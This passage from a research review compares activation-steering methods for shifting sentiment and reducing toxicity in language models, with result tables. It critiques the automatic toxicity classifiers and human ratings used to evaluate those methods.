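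The sentiment results do not fully support the researchers' claim that GCAV consistently beat the other methods. Model arithmetic had the highest success rate on the ordinary model, although its perplexity was 45, compared with 4 for GCAV-Output. Prompting came within three points of GCAV-Output's success rate on the chat model and within one point on the ordinary model, with lower perplexity on both. The comparison also lacks a score for the unsteered models. In Turner and colleagues' 2024 tests, the same classifier labeled 42% to 45% of unsteered continuations of negative reviews as positive. Llama 2 may behave differently, but some of the success rates in the table could be only slightly higher than they would be without steering.

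The calculated strengths were weakly correlated with the toxicity of the prompt (0.23 for GCAV-Input and 0.15 for GCAV-Output). This may not be a fault, because the classifier estimates whether the response will be toxic, and a model may answer an abusive prompt politely. But it leaves open whether GCAV works because it varies the strength, and GCAV also differs from ActAdd in its training examples, its direction and the layers it changes. Comparing GCAV with a version that uses the same vector at a fixed strength would isolate the effect of varying the strength.

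The method can also steer several traits at once by finding the smallest total strength that meets every target. When Zhang and colleagues increased the strength of a sports vector on the chat model, the text focused more on sports, while its formality and positive sentiment stayed fairly stable. Increasing the strength with ActAdd hardly affected the topic but changed the other two traits considerably. Zhang and colleagues did not steer sentiment and toxicity together, which would have tested the overlap that Jorgensen and colleagues found.

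Some of the topic samples suggest that the vector can make a word more likely even where it doesn't make sense. In one, a model steered towards sports was asked how to make a bomb, and it refused to help with a bomb "or any other dangerous sports equipment".

### What short texts and automatic scores can establish

ActAdd affects both sentiment and toxicity when a steered model is compared with the same unsteered model under the same settings, which is a sound way to test whether a vector changes a score. Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. For example, unsteered OPT's success rate on negative reviews differed by 30 points between two studies, more than twice the improvement ActAdd produced in that model.

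The generated texts are also short. Pei and colleagues, whose tests several of these studies adapted, gave models the first 32 tokens of a review and had them write 64 more. Their toxicity test used 32-token continuations. These are a few sentences at most, so the results don't show whether a vector still works after several paragraphs or makes a long text repetitive. This matters most for ActAdd, which changes only the opening of the prompt.

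Human raters can check whether a lower toxicity score corresponds to less abusive text. Pei and colleagues had raters label 400 continuations from OPT and 400 from PREADD, and the raters judged 56.0% of the OPT continuations toxic, compared with 43.8% of those from PREADD. The main results for ActAdd, mean-centring and GCAV come only from automatic measures. A classifier doesn't measure whether a positive continuation makes sense after a complaint, and cosine similarity measures only whether the two are about similar things.

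Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, found that steering with a fixed vector was reliable only on inputs similar to those used to make the vector. Using more than about 80 examples brought little further improvement, so collecting more of the same kind of text is unlikely to make steering reliable on other inputs.

The tasks favour a fixed vector because the desired change is the same for every input. All negative reviews should become positive, and all toxic openings should get harmless continuations. The tasks don't test whether a fixed vector also works when different inputs need different changes.

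## Experiments that steer selectively to reduce toxicity

Adding a vector to every activation also changes text that was already harmless. Several methods try to avoid this by limiting the change to particular neurons, inputs, tokens or coordinates. If a selective method reduces toxicity as much as a fixed vector with fewer side effects, then steering may not be "context-independent" in the third sense, that the same change is desirable on every input.

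Most of these studies measure side effects by the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Neither test contains much text that needs detoxifying.

### Damping the neurons that detect toxicity

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treat every neuron outside the attention blocks as a possible toxicity detector. They run 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments through a model and record each neuron's highest response to each comment. From these they calculate the neuron's AUROC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher response than a random non-toxic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. If a neuron's responses are 3 and 5 for two toxic comments and 1 and 4 for two non-toxic ones, the toxic comment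 gets the higher response in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Their method, AURA, multiplies the response of every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by a damping factor:

damping factor = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

AURA halves the response of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 and sets the response of a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, to zero. The formula has no strength parameter to tune, and the scaling factors can be built permanently into the model's weights. The factors are the same for every input, so AURA selects which neurons to dampen, not which texts to act on. The size of the change still depends on the input, because halving a response of 4 removes 2, while halving a response of 0.1 removes 0.05.

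The researchers tested seven models on 5,000 openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The toxicity scores below summarise 25 continuations per opening.

| Model | Toxicity, toxic openings | Toxicity, harmless openings | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.751 → 0.679 | 0.282 → 0.183 | 29.07 → 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.737 → 0.522 | 0.286 → 0.087 | 9.00 → 9.52 |
| MPT-7B | 0.698 → 0.528 | 0.233 → 0.094 | 5.98 → 6.32 |
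| Llama 2 7B | 0.746 → 0.572 | 0.280 → 0.122 | 5.98 → 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.738 → 0.486 | 0.283 → 0.088 | 6.24 → 6.96 |

In all seven models, toxicity fell by a larger proportion after harmless openings than after toxic ones. In Mistral, for example, it fell by 69% after harmless openings and 34% after toxic ones. Models can still produce abuse after a harmless opening, so a method that steered only after toxic openings would miss much of this improvement.

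In five models, AURA did better than setting the strongest detectors to zero. In Llama 2 and Mistral, zeroing lowered toxicity further, with similar or lower perplexity. But in Llama 2 it also cut accuracy on common-sense questions from 0.531 to 0.489, while AURA lowered it only to 0.529. Zeroing also requires choosing how many neurons to silence for each model, and silencing too many raised both toxicity and perplexity.

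In a control experiment on MPT-7B, the researchers damped randomly chosen neurons. Perplexity rose, but toxicity hardly changed. Reducing toxicity therefore depends on which neurons are damped, and even a change unrelated to toxicity can harm a model's predictions.

### Moving toxic activations onto non-toxic ones

Adding a difference of means moves every activation by the same amount, even if activations on toxic text vary more than those on non-toxic text. Activation transport (AcT), a method by Rodriguez and colleagues, instead maps the distribution of activations on toxic text onto the distribution on non-toxic text.

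For a single neuron, the map that moves the values least overall pairs them in order of size. Suppose a neuron has values of 5, 1 and 3 on three toxic texts and 1, 2 and 0 on three non-toxic ones. Sorting both lists pairs 1 with 0, 3 with 1, and 5 with 2. A straight line fits these pairs exactly:

new value = 0.5 × old value − 0.5

The difference of means would subtract 2 from every toxic value and give −1, 1 and 3. The average would be right, but two of the three values would lie outside the non-toxic range. The line moves the largest value by 3 and the smallest by only 1, but it also changes values that were already non-toxic. For example, it would move a 2 on harmless text to 0.5.

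Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of activation transport in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. Mean-AcT adds a difference of means, and Linear-AcT uses a linear map. In the sequential form of each, they calculated each layer's change after applying the changes at earlier layers, so that later layers would not correct a difference already removed.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that such methods still leave some of the difference uncorrected. Their own method, PID steering, borrows a formula from industrial controllers, with proportional, integral and derivative terms:

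vector added = *a* × current difference + *b* × sum of earlier differences + *c* × (current difference − previous difference)

"Difference" means the average non-toxic activation minus the average toxic activation at a layer, after steering at the earlier layers. Suppose one coordinate of this difference is −4, −2 and −1 at three successive layers, and *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. At the third layer, the formula gives −1 − 0.6 + 0.05 = −1.55. The second term strengthens the push because the difference has persisted, and the third weakens it slightly because the difference is shrinking.

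The researchers calculate all these differences beforehand from averages over training texts. When the model generates text, at each layer every input gets the same vector. PID steering corrects errors left by earlier layers but does not adapt to the text.

The table shows results on 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, averaged over ten runs. Toxicity is the percentage of outputs that a RoBERTa-based classifier labelled toxic. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference between two mean activations, and inference-time intervention (ITI) moves activations perpendicular to a classifier's decision boundary. Both AcT rows use the sequential form.

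| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU | Llama-3-8B: toxicity | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | 14.69 | 53.0 | 5.57 | 9.71 | 65.5 |
| CAA | 1.20 | 14.60 | 51.7 | 1.82 | 9.40 | 64.3 |
| AURA | 2.12 | 14.18 | 53.0 | 1.90 | 9.52 | 65.5 |
| ITI | 0.74 | 14.90 | 52.6 | 1.60 | 9.48 | 64.7 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.68 | 14.92 | 51.8 | 1.21 | 9.83 | 64.2 |
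| Linear-AcT | 1.00 | 14.98 | 51.5 | 1.68 | 9.48 | 64.5 |
| PID steering | 0.51 | 15.22 | 51.3 | 0.72 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

PID steering had the lowest toxicity in both models, but in Gemma it also had the highest perplexity and the lowest MMLU score, so it may have just steered more strongly than the other methods. The Llama results are more convincing because PID steering beat Mean-AcT on all three measures, although the toxicity scores varied considerably between runs. Linear-AcT, which uses a more flexible map, left more toxicity than Mean-AcT in both models.

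In Gemma, AURA left more toxicity than any other method except ActAdd, but it had the smallest effect on perplexity and hardly changed the MMLU score. A single metric is therefore not enough to compare the methods, and a fair test of selectivity has to compare their side effects at equal toxicity.

### Steering only beyond a boundary

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, make the change depend on the current activation. They train a linear classifier at each layer to estimate how toxic a text is and choose the highest estimate they will accept. LiSeCo leaves an activation alone if it is within this limit. Otherwise, it moves the activation back to the boundary with essentially the same calculation as GCAV, dividing the gap between the current score and the boundary score by the length of the classifier's weight vector. LiSeCo can also set a lower limit to keep a trait within a range.

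How selective LiSeCo is depends on the limit it sets on the estimated probability of toxicity. In their comparison with other methods, Cheng and Amo Alonso set this limit at 0.5%, which is a classifier score of −5.29. If the classifier's weight vector has a length of 5, an activation with a score of 2 has to move by 1.46. An activation with a score of −3 has to move by 0.46, even though the classifier gives it only about a 5% chance of being toxic. With a limit this strict, LiSeCo can change many activations that most people would consider harmless.

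The researchers tested LiSeCo on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with ten-word openings, half of which had led the unsteered model to write toxic text. Each model had only 160 to 186 openings because toxic continuations were rare. On the openings that had led to toxic text, LiSeCo reduced toxicity about as well as the other methods, including ActAdd and Linear-AcT, and kept perplexity close to that of the unsteered model. The researchers used a separate model to measure the perplexity of the generated text and did not run MMLU.

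Cheng and Amo Alonso also report that LiSeCo mostly did not intervene when the text was already harmless, while the methods that always intervene sometimes made such text worse. This is the most important comparison for conditional steering, but it does not isolate the effect of the boundary, because ActAdd and Linear-AcT also use different directions or maps. The researchers did not test LiSeCo's direction at a fixed strength.

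The formula guarantees that the classifier's estimate ends up within the limit, but some outputs were still toxic even under the strictest limits. Varying the limit changed sentiment over a wider range than toxicity, even though the linear classifiers were more accurate for toxicity (about 90%) than for sentiment (about 80%). A trait that is easier to detect in the activations is therefore not necessarily easier to control.

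### A gate for each token

Conditional activation steering (CAST), by Bruce W. Lee and colleagues, decides whether to steer by measuring how similar an activation is to a condition direction. If the similarity passes a threshold, CAST adds a separate steering vector. Otherwise it does not steer.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace this switch with a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1. Their method, DSAS, calculates the value separately for each token and layer, using a logistic regression classifier's estimate of the probability that the activation comes from toxic text. The gate then sets how much of the steered activation to use:

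new activation = (1 − gate) × activation + gate × steered activation

When the underlying method adds a vector, this simplifies to:

new activation = activation + gate × strength × steering vector

With a strength of 2, a token with a gate value of 0.9 gets 1.8 times the vector, while a token with a value of 0.1 gets 0.2 times. Ordinary steering at a strength of 1 would add the same vector to both tokens. DSAS can be combined with methods that do more than add a vector, because it only mixes the original activation with the steered one.

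The researchers trained the gate on 32 toxic sentences and 32 non-toxic control sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They averaged the activations over each sentence, reduced the averages to five dimensions and fitted a logistic regression at each layer. Another 32 non-toxic sentences helped define the steering direction. Although the gate acts on single tokens, it was trained on whole sentences because the training data has no labels for individual words.

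The researchers tested the gate on two datasets not used to train it. It classified 76% to 80% of 600 comments correctly. In 2,000 posts where people had marked the toxic passages, a marked token in a toxic post got a higher gate value than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time. The gate therefore finds toxic words much better than chance, but it steers many harmless words and misses some toxic ones.

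In the main experiment, three models responded to prompts from the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) dataset, and a RoBERTa-based classifier scored the output. The researchers varied the strength of each method and compared the resulting toxicity, perplexity and MMLU scores. At a given level of toxicity, methods with the gate generally had lower perplexity and higher MMLU scores than the same methods without it.

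The table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering the MMLU score by no more than 3%. Each cell gives toxicity in per cent, then perplexity, then MMLU. LinEAS is a version of activation transport that learns the maps for all layers together.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50 / 13.65 / 60.8 | 18.53 / 14.81 / 53.1 | 29.39 / 10.66 / 74.2 |
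| CAST | 11.46 / 14.28 / 59.1 | 14.07 / 14.83 / 53.1 | 11.13 / 11.12 / 74.3 |
| CAA | 13.67 / 14.27 / 60.0 | 4.51 / 15.52 / 51.8 | 14.19 / 11.12 / 73.1 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 / 14.16 / 59.8 | 3.48 / 14.78 / 51.8 | 9.79 / 11.02 / 73.0 |
| ITI | 16.50 / 13.95 / 59.8 | 6.97 / 14.98 / 52.2 | 18.76 / 11.00 / 72.7 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79 / 14.10 / 60.0 | 3.17 / 14.90 / 51.5 | 13.84 / 11.09 / 72.7 |
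| LinEAS | 9.78 / 13.95 / 59.2 | 6.50 / 14.78 / 52.0 | 15.57 / 11.04 / 73.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 / 14.32 / 59.5 | 2.26 / 15.48 / 51.6 | 12.80 / 11.09 / 73.8 |

DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons between a steering method with its gate and the same method without it. For example, adding the gate to CAA in Gemma reduced toxicity from 4.51% to 3.48% and perplexity from 15.52 to 14.78, and barely changed the MMLU score. Because the underlying method stays the same, this is much better evidence for conditional steering than a comparison between unrelated methods.

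Steering with a poor gate can reduce toxicity less than steering without one. In Gemma, CAST lowered toxicity only to 14.07%, compared with 4.51% for ungated CAA, because CAST's condition was rarely met. Perplexity and MMLU hardly changed because CAST rarely steered the model. In this experiment, CAST also decided only once per output whether to steer, so it could not respond if the text turned abusive later.

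The researchers also trained the gate and the LinEAS maps together. When the only training objective was to make toxic activations resemble non-toxic ones, the gate stayed almost fully open for all text, so they had to add a penalty for changing the control sentences. Conditional methods of this kind therefore assume that harmless text should stay as it is, an assumption that the training does not test.

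### A gate for each coordinate

DSAS can weaken the steering vector, but it still changes every coordinate of the activation. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) add two gates that determine which coordinates to change. They call these coordinates neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream, not the feed-forward neurons that Lee and colleagues studied.

The separability gate selects coordinates that carry information about toxicity. The researchers calculate each coordinate's AUROC and keep the coordinate if the result is far enough from 0.5 in either direction:

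distance of AUROC from 0.5 > 7 × √((toxic examples + non-toxic examples + 1) / (12 × toxic examples × non-toxic examples))

The square root is the standard deviation of the AUROC that chance would produce. With the 5,000 examples of each kind in the toxicity experiment, the formula keeps coordinates with an AUROC below about 0.46 or above about 0.54. An AUROC that far from 0.5 is very unlikely to be accidental, but a coordinate that passes the test can still be a weak detector. The selection is the same for every input.

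The posterior gate then checks, at each token, whether a coordinate's current value looks more like toxic or non-toxic text. It treats the values on each kind of text as a normal distribution and calculates:

probability of toxic = toxic density / (toxic density + non-toxic density)

The gate opens if the resulting probability is above 0.5. Suppose a coordinate averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. GAPS would change a value of 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.73, but not a value of 0.5, which gives 0.27.

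The full change to each coordinate is:

change = strength × token gate × separability gate × posterior gate × steering vector's value

The token gate comes from CAST or DSAS. Suppose the token gate and the strength are both 1, and the steering vector is (−2.0, −1.0, 0.1). Suppose also that the first coordinate of the activation currently looks toxic, the second already looks non-toxic, and the third carries no reliable information. Steering then changes the activation by (−2.0, 0, 0).

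Fereidouni and colleagues tested the method at layer 15 of Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. They generated ten continuations for each of 500 toxic openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* and again scored them with a RoBERTa-based classifier. The table uses the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as the DSAS experiment, but its MMLU figure is the average probability the model gives to the correct answer.

| Method | Gemma-3: toxicity (%) | Perplexity | MMLU | Qwen-3: toxicity (%) | Perplexity | MMLU |
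|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 16.06 | 0.586 | 6.42 | 13.43 | 0.539 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 15.88 | 0.570 | 3.56 | 14.00 | 0.550 |
| CAST, separability gate | 2.78 | 16.14 | 0.570 | 3.20 | 13.99 | 0.546 |
| CAST, posterior gate | 3.06 | 15.47 | 0.571 | 2.16 | 13.97 | 0.542 |
| CAST, both gates | 2.14 | 15.70 | 0.569 | 2.12 | 14.02 | 0.546 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 15.76 | 0.573 | 4.06 | 13.80 | 0.545 |
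| DSAS, separability gate | 2.06 | 16.34 | 0.571 | 3.18 | 14.01 | 0.544 |
| DSAS, posterior gate | 1.26 | 15.29 | 0.572 | 1.86 | 14.08 | 0.540 |
| DSAS, both gates | 0.48 | 16.54 | 0.569 | 2.32 | 14.07 | 0.538 |

The best result was for Gemma, where adding both gates to DSAS cut toxicity from 3.52% to 0.48%, or from 176 toxic continuations in 5,000 to 24. The researchers chose the factor of 7 in the separability gate by trying several values in this same setting, but the choice made little difference. Factors from 5 to 9 gave toxicity between 0.40% and 0.70%.

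In Qwen, DSAS worked better with the posterior gate alone than with both gates. CAST also performed much closer to DSAS in this study, and beat it in Qwen. This may be because Fereidouni and colleagues recalculated the CAST gate at each token.

The researchers compared the posterior gate with a simpler one that opens whenever a value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the toxic average. The posterior gate did better in all eight combinations of model, token gate and task. Toxic and non-toxic values overlap heavily, so the simpler gate often changes coordinates that fit non-toxic text equally well. But the simpler gate probably also changes more coordinates, so the comparison doesn't show whether the posterior gate did better because it selects more suitable coordinates or because it changes fewer of them.

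The table has no row for unconditional steering, but the researchers plot it at a range of strengths. Both CAST and DSAS had lower perplexity than unconditional steering at equal toxicity. The MMLU results were less consistent. In Qwen, all the methods, conditional or not, performed about equally over most of the toxicity range.

### Whether the gain comes from toxicity or from steering less

DSAS and GAPS both report that, at equal toxicity, conditional steering has an advantage over making the same change on every input, at least in perplexity. If that change were equally desirable on every input, skipping or weakening it on some of them would lose some of the benefit, and conditional steering should have no advantage. Taken at face value, the results therefore count against the claim that making the same change everywhere reduces toxicity equally well.

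A rival explanation is that adding any vector moves activations away from the values the model learned to work with, which makes its predictions worse. A Wikipedia sentence contains no abuse to remove, so steering would only worsen the model's predictions on it. The same would be true of steering for almost any trait when the text already has or lacks that trait as desired. If so, conditional steering does better because it avoids this general harm on text that doesn't need steering, and its advantage reveals little about toxicity in particular.

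The design of the experiments makes this explanation plausible. Both studies measure toxicity on prompts likely to produce toxic text, and side effects on Wikipedia and MMLU. A gate can therefore do well by distinguishing those prompts from Wikipedia and MMLU text. Neither study includes a request where abusive language would be appropriate. The results show that steering harmless text has unwanted side effects, but they don't show that anyone would want toxic text left unsteered.

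Other results suggest that gating is useful beyond reducing toxicity. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues built a vector that steers from sentences about bananas towards refusals. When they added it unconditionally, a story beginning "Once upon a time" turned into text about computer programming, but with DSAS it remained a story about an old man, even at twice the strength. In an image model, they used DSAS to blur pictures of bananas, castles and four other subjects while leaving most other pictures nearly intact.

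One experiment rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that weakening the steering evenly is enough. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the gate's training data for CAA in the smaller Qwen model. With enough noise, the gate stayed close to 0.5 for all text, which halved the steering strength everywhere, and the advantage over ordinary CAA disappeared. The gate therefore needs information about which text is toxic. But a gate near 0.5 still steers every token, so the experiment does not test steering fewer tokens at full strength.

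A shuffled gate would test that. Researchers could assign the values that DSAS produces to random tokens across toxic and harmless text, then adjust the strength until toxicity matched that of the real gate. If perplexity matched too, acting strongly on fewer tokens would be enough to explain the gain. For GAPS, researchers could similarly change the same number of coordinates as the posterior gate does, but choose them at random. Neither study includes these controls.

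Even if the real gate performed better, its advantage might come only from avoiding text where steering has no benefit. To measure how much damage steering does in general, researchers could add the toxicity vector and random vectors of the same length to activations on harmless text. Equal damage would support this explanation, while greater damage from the toxicity vector would suggest that its direction also carries something the model uses for harmless text. In the closest existing test, Suau and colleagues damped random neurons. They confirmed that arbitrary changes can raise perplexity, but they did not test added vectors.

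Comparing several traits under the same conditions would be even more informative. Fereidouni and colleagues also tested removing seven concepts, including football, clouds and babies, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each concept was still present. As percentages of their unsteered values, the concept score fell from 68% to 53% and toxicity fell from 54% to 7% when both gates were added to DSAS in Gemma. The gates also reduced toxicity proportionally more than concepts in the other three combinations of model and token gate.

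This could mean that choosing coordinates matters more for toxicity, but the two tests differed in other ways. The toxicity experiment used 5,000 examples of each kind to build the vector and gates, compared with 700 for each concept, and the scores came from different judges. A better comparison, which none of these studies makes, would use equal amounts of data to build vectors for toxicity, sentiment and emotional support, then steer with and without the same kind of gate. People would also need to rate whether each reply suited its input, since a reply can have normal perplexity and still congratulate someone on a bereavement. If gating helped much more with emotional support than with toxicity, that would be evidence that support depends more on context.

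## Checks on the sentiment and toxicity scores, and on side effects

When steering lowers a toxicity score, the text may have become less abusive or may have lost something else that the classifier reacts to. Almost all the results described so far depend on such scores, as does much of the case for calling toxicity context-independent in the second sense, that a reader can judge a text without seeing what came before. Experiments with human raters test directly whether readers can do this.

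### The same comment with and without its conversation

In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 news-site comments that raters had judged in isolation and had new raters judge them with the preceding comment in view. Each comment's score was the share of raters who called it toxic. With the preceding comment in view, the score stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the researchers converted each score to a toxic or non-toxic label, 94.7% of comments kept the same label.

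Context greatly changed the ratings of a few comments. One reply accused another commenter of "bigotry and racism", and 70% of the raters who saw it alone called it toxic. None of the raters who also saw the comment it answered did. That comment complained that newcomers had ruined their own country and would now ruin this one. Another reply called someone a tattle-tale, and the share of raters who called it toxic rose from 37% to 80% with context. Some of the smaller changes probably come from using different raters, since two groups rarely agree exactly.

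The 94.7% figure offers limited reassurance because raters unanimously found most of the comments harmless either way. In a much larger collection from the same source, which Yue and Vance (2026) analysed in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, raters called only 7.6% of comments toxic. If the rate was similar in the smaller set, the 5.3% of labels that changed could include a large share of the toxic comments.

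An earlier test, *Toxicity Detection* (2020), had one group of raters label 250 Wikipedia discussion comments with context and another group label them without it, and found that context changed 13 labels, or 5.2%. Later papers disagree about the direction of those changes. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) and *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) report that most went from non-toxic to toxic, while Xenos and colleagues, who cite the test as their own previous work, say that raters with context found fewer comments toxic. Thirteen comments are too few to show whether context generally makes raters find comments more or less toxic.

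The effect was larger when raters saw more of the conversation. According to the summary in *Graphically Speaking*, raters in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) labelled 18% of 8,000 tweets abusive without the preceding thread and 10% when they could read all of it.

Toxicity ratings also depend on who reads the comment. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, with half the ratings from members of the group concerned and half from other people. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often. Adding a conversation as context made posts about Muslims, women and Black people more likely to be judged toxic, and posts about the other five groups less likely. GPT-4o wrote one harmful and one benign conversation for each post, so the results show that context can change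 a judgement, but not how often it does so online.

Readers can therefore judge most ordinary comments without context, mainly because most are harmless in any context. They do worse on comments that someone might have reason to flag. The usual steering tests cannot measure the effect of context, because *RealToxicityPrompts* consists of half-sentences from web pages, with no conversation around them.

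Perspective API gives a short text the same score regardless of who wrote it or what came before it. If researchers measure toxicity only with such a tool, toxicity will seem not to depend on context, even if people would judge the same text differently in different conversations.

Giving the classifier more text does not necessarily solve the problem. When Xenos and colleagues put the preceding comment in front of the one Perspective had to score, Perspective's error fell on comments whose human ratings depended on context, but it was still larger there than on other comments. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) makes the more basic objection that even a context-aware classifier treats toxicity as a fixed property of the text and uses context only to estimate it better. The paper instead locates toxicity in the exchange between speaker and audience.

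None of these studies repeated the experiment with supportive replies, so they don't test the usual claim that emotional support depends on context more than toxicity does. If context changed 5% of toxicity labels but 40% of judgements about whether a reply was supportive, that would be good evidence for the claim.

### What else a classifier reacts to

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective, the toxicity scorer built by Google's Jigsaw unit. In an early test by Jigsaw, the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Later studies found that Perspective overrates the toxicity of African-American English and reclaimed slurs, and misses hostility that depends on background knowledge. One insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training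 data or how, so outsiders can measure these differences but can't trace their cause.

Because of such errors, researchers could unintentionally lower the toxicity score without reducing abuse, if their steering vector made a model stop mentioning gay people or stop writing in dialect. They could check for this by counting identity terms in the text before and after steering.

Language models used as judges also make errors. Yue and Vance compared the models' labels with crowd ratings on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled a friendly recommendation to read an article as toxic when it addressed "you", but not when the same sentence said "they". All seven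 language models in the study had this bias against second-person wording.

Haiku tends to overrate the toxicity of comments that address someone. Such comments are more common deeper in a thread, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed a fall of 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise, but showing Haiku the preceding comment made the rise larger. The same bias could distort steering results, because the loving vector that Jorgensen and colleagues used produced romantic verse addressed to "you", and supportive replies usually address the reader too.

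A little algebra shows when errors of this kind matter:

measured toxic share = detection rate × truly toxic share + false-alarm rate × harmless share

If steering leaves both rates unchanged, the equation gives:

measured change = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true change

If steering leaves the classifier's detection and false-alarm rates unchanged, the classifier understates the improvement but gets its direction right, as long as it flags toxic text more often than harmless text. If steering changes either rate, the classifier can report an improvement that didn't happen. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are toxic both before and after steering, and the classifier detects 80% of them. If the steered text contains fewer words that confuse the classifier, so that it wrongly flags 6% of harmless outputs instead of 12%, the measured toxic share drops from 18.8% to 13.4%, a fall of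 more than a quarter, even though the true share is unchanged.

Yue and Vance prove a more general version of this for comparisons within conversations. They also show that high overall agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Even with a classifier whose kappa is 0.9 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), the estimated change in toxicity could be anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level of reply. They recommend having people label a sample and using those labels to correct the classifier's estimate. For steering, people would need to label both steered and unsteered outputs, as Pei and colleagues did with 400 of each.

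The vector and the classifier may also share errors. Lee and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on Jigsaw comments and scored the results with Perspective, while Yang and colleagues used Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw data. If the Jigsaw annotators treated identity terms as a sign of toxicity, steering could make the model use those terms less often, and the classifier would rate the output as less toxic for that reason. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar loop in which researchers used Perspective to label training data for a detoxification method and then to evaluate it. A second classifier is a useful check only if its training labels come from a different source.

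### Changing scores, and the end of Perspective

Perspective's scores for the same text have changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, and it did not publish version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another toxicity benchmark.

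A new method can therefore look better than an old one because researchers scored its output later. They can avoid this problem by scoring steered and unsteered text at about the same time, but not by copying a baseline from an older paper.

Perspective's scores also don't correspond directly to how many readers would object. Jigsaw scaled them against a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike most real text, so a fall from 0.45 to 0.25 doesn't mean a reader is 20 percentage points less likely to find the text toxic. The API scores only the first 501 characters, which hardly matters for continuations of 20 or 30 tokens, but it would miss any abuse after that point in a long reply.

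As of October 2026, existing users can still score text with Jigsaw's Perspective API, but the service ends after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February, and it offers no help with moving to another tool.

After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a Perspective-based steering experiment with the original measure. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive won't include scores for a steered model's new outputs, which differ with every run. Researchers who kept their old outputs can score them with another classifier. Others will have to run the steered and unsteered models again and check whether the difference has the same direction and a similar relative size.

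The alternatives to Perspective also have weaknesses. Detoxify is open, so researchers can keep a fixed copy, but according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service can change while its name stays the same, as Perspective did. With open models such as Llama Guard, researchers write the definition of harmful text into the prompt, so two studies can use the same model and measure different things.

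### Sarcasm, mixed opinions and targets

Sarcasm raises similar questions about sentiment scores. "Great, another two-hour delay" contains a positive word but expresses annoyance, which readers recognize only if they know that delays are unwelcome. "You've been a huge help" may be sincere or sarcastic depending on what the other person did. Tigges and colleagues found that a word's position along the sentiment direction changes after a negation, but unlike a negation, the clue to sarcasm may not appear in the text.

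Mixed opinions are a problem for any single sentiment score. "The food was superb, but the waiter insulted my mother" could get the same middling score as a list of opening hours. A steering vector could raise the score by strengthening the praise, removing the complaint or changing the subject, which are very different results for anyone using the text.

A text can also express different sentiments about different things. "This camera makes my old one look like a toy" praises one camera and disparages another. In the film-review tests, a continuation that stopped discussing a bad film and praised a better one could count as a success, even though the reviewer's opinion of the first film had not changed. Relevance scores would not reliably catch this, since the continuation would still be about films.

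Readers can probably judge sentiment without context more easily in product reviews, which usually name their subject, than in conversation. The experiment that Xenos and colleagues ran on toxicity would also work for sentiment. Raters would score sentiment towards each person or thing separately, once with the conversation and once without. A classifier's reliability on reviews is not evidence about what those ratings would show.

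### Effects on factuality, bias and refusals

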